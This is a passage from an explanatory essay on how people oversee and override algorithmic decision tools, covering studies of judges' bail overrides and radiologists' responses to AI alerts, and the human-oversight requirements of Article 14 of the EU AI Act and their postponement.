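*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions, in which judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant and can override it. For 90% of the judges, the overrides were less accurate than the algorithm would have been, and most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

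These results are compatible because a person may be good at responding to errors introduced by a fault but poor at improving on a working algorithm by departing from it. The child-welfare study examined the first ability, and the bail study examined the second.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women in Germany's breast screening programme. The researchers included staff of the software's maker. When a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. This happened for 3,959 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 73%. Women who are not recalled for further tests do not get a biopsy, so the researchers could not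 immediately tell how many of the rejections were right.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists at work in three departments of a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. When a tool's result differed from the radiologists' judgment, it came with no explanation and left them less certain. Radiologists in one department regularly probed the tool's results and took them into account, while those in the other two mostly set them aside. It seems plausible that editable findings would have helped those two departments, since a radiologist could have seen which finding caused the disagreement. But the tools had no such controls, so the study could not test this.

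In all of these studies, an override records what the person decided, but usually not which part of the reasoning they rejected. For example, two judges might each release a defendant whom the algorithm classed as high-risk. One knows that the defendant's file wrongly lists a missed hearing. The other knows that the defendant has just found steady work, which the algorithm does not consider. The two decisions would look the same in the court's data, even though correcting an input would have dealt with the first case and the second would have needed a new variable or an override.

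Bail data have another gap, because a detained defendant cannot miss a hearing. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, which they could do because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. To compare editing with overriding, a court or hospital would similarly have to assign staff at random to a version they can edit or one they can only override. If keen staff chose to use the editing controls and made better decisions, the staff rather than the controls might be the reason, as with the more diligent participants in the sparrow study.

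### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these powers. The AI Act sets conditions for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in medicine, hiring, credit, education and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

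- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 does not require editable reasoning. A knee model without a concept layer could comply if it came with good documentation and training, and if the radiologist could replace its grade and switch it off. The required powers are the two lowest levels in Herrmann's ranking: rejecting or pausing the system, and changing the decision in the current case. The words "intervene in its operation" could cover correcting an intermediate value, but the only example the article gives is a stop button. A model with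 sliders for ten concepts would not comply if the radiologist could not disregard the resulting grade.

Most of the article describes what Baum and Laux call a switch, which lets a person change a decision that the system would otherwise produce. The article contains one gate, for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The article doesn't require that these people have access to the features that led to the match.

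The Act is vague about what counts as enough understanding. In *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, written shortly before the Act's text was final, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues complain that many of its terms lack detail because theories of how people interact with AI are still in development. For example, providers must state a system's accuracy and limitations, but the Act does not specify how fully or by what method. Calero Valdez and colleagues also argue that oversight depends on how well users perceive, understand and can predict how a system processes information. If so, a test of oversight would have to involve users, not just list the system's features.

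Compliance could come to mean only having the right procedures on paper. In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise two voluntary frameworks, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for checking that an organisation has processes for managing risk but not whether a system's decisions are correct. They want systems whose logic auditors can verify, trace and correct. That goes well beyond what Article 14 requires, though a provider might choose such a design as one way of meeting it.

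These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 14. According to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Software that ranks job applicants would belong to the first group.
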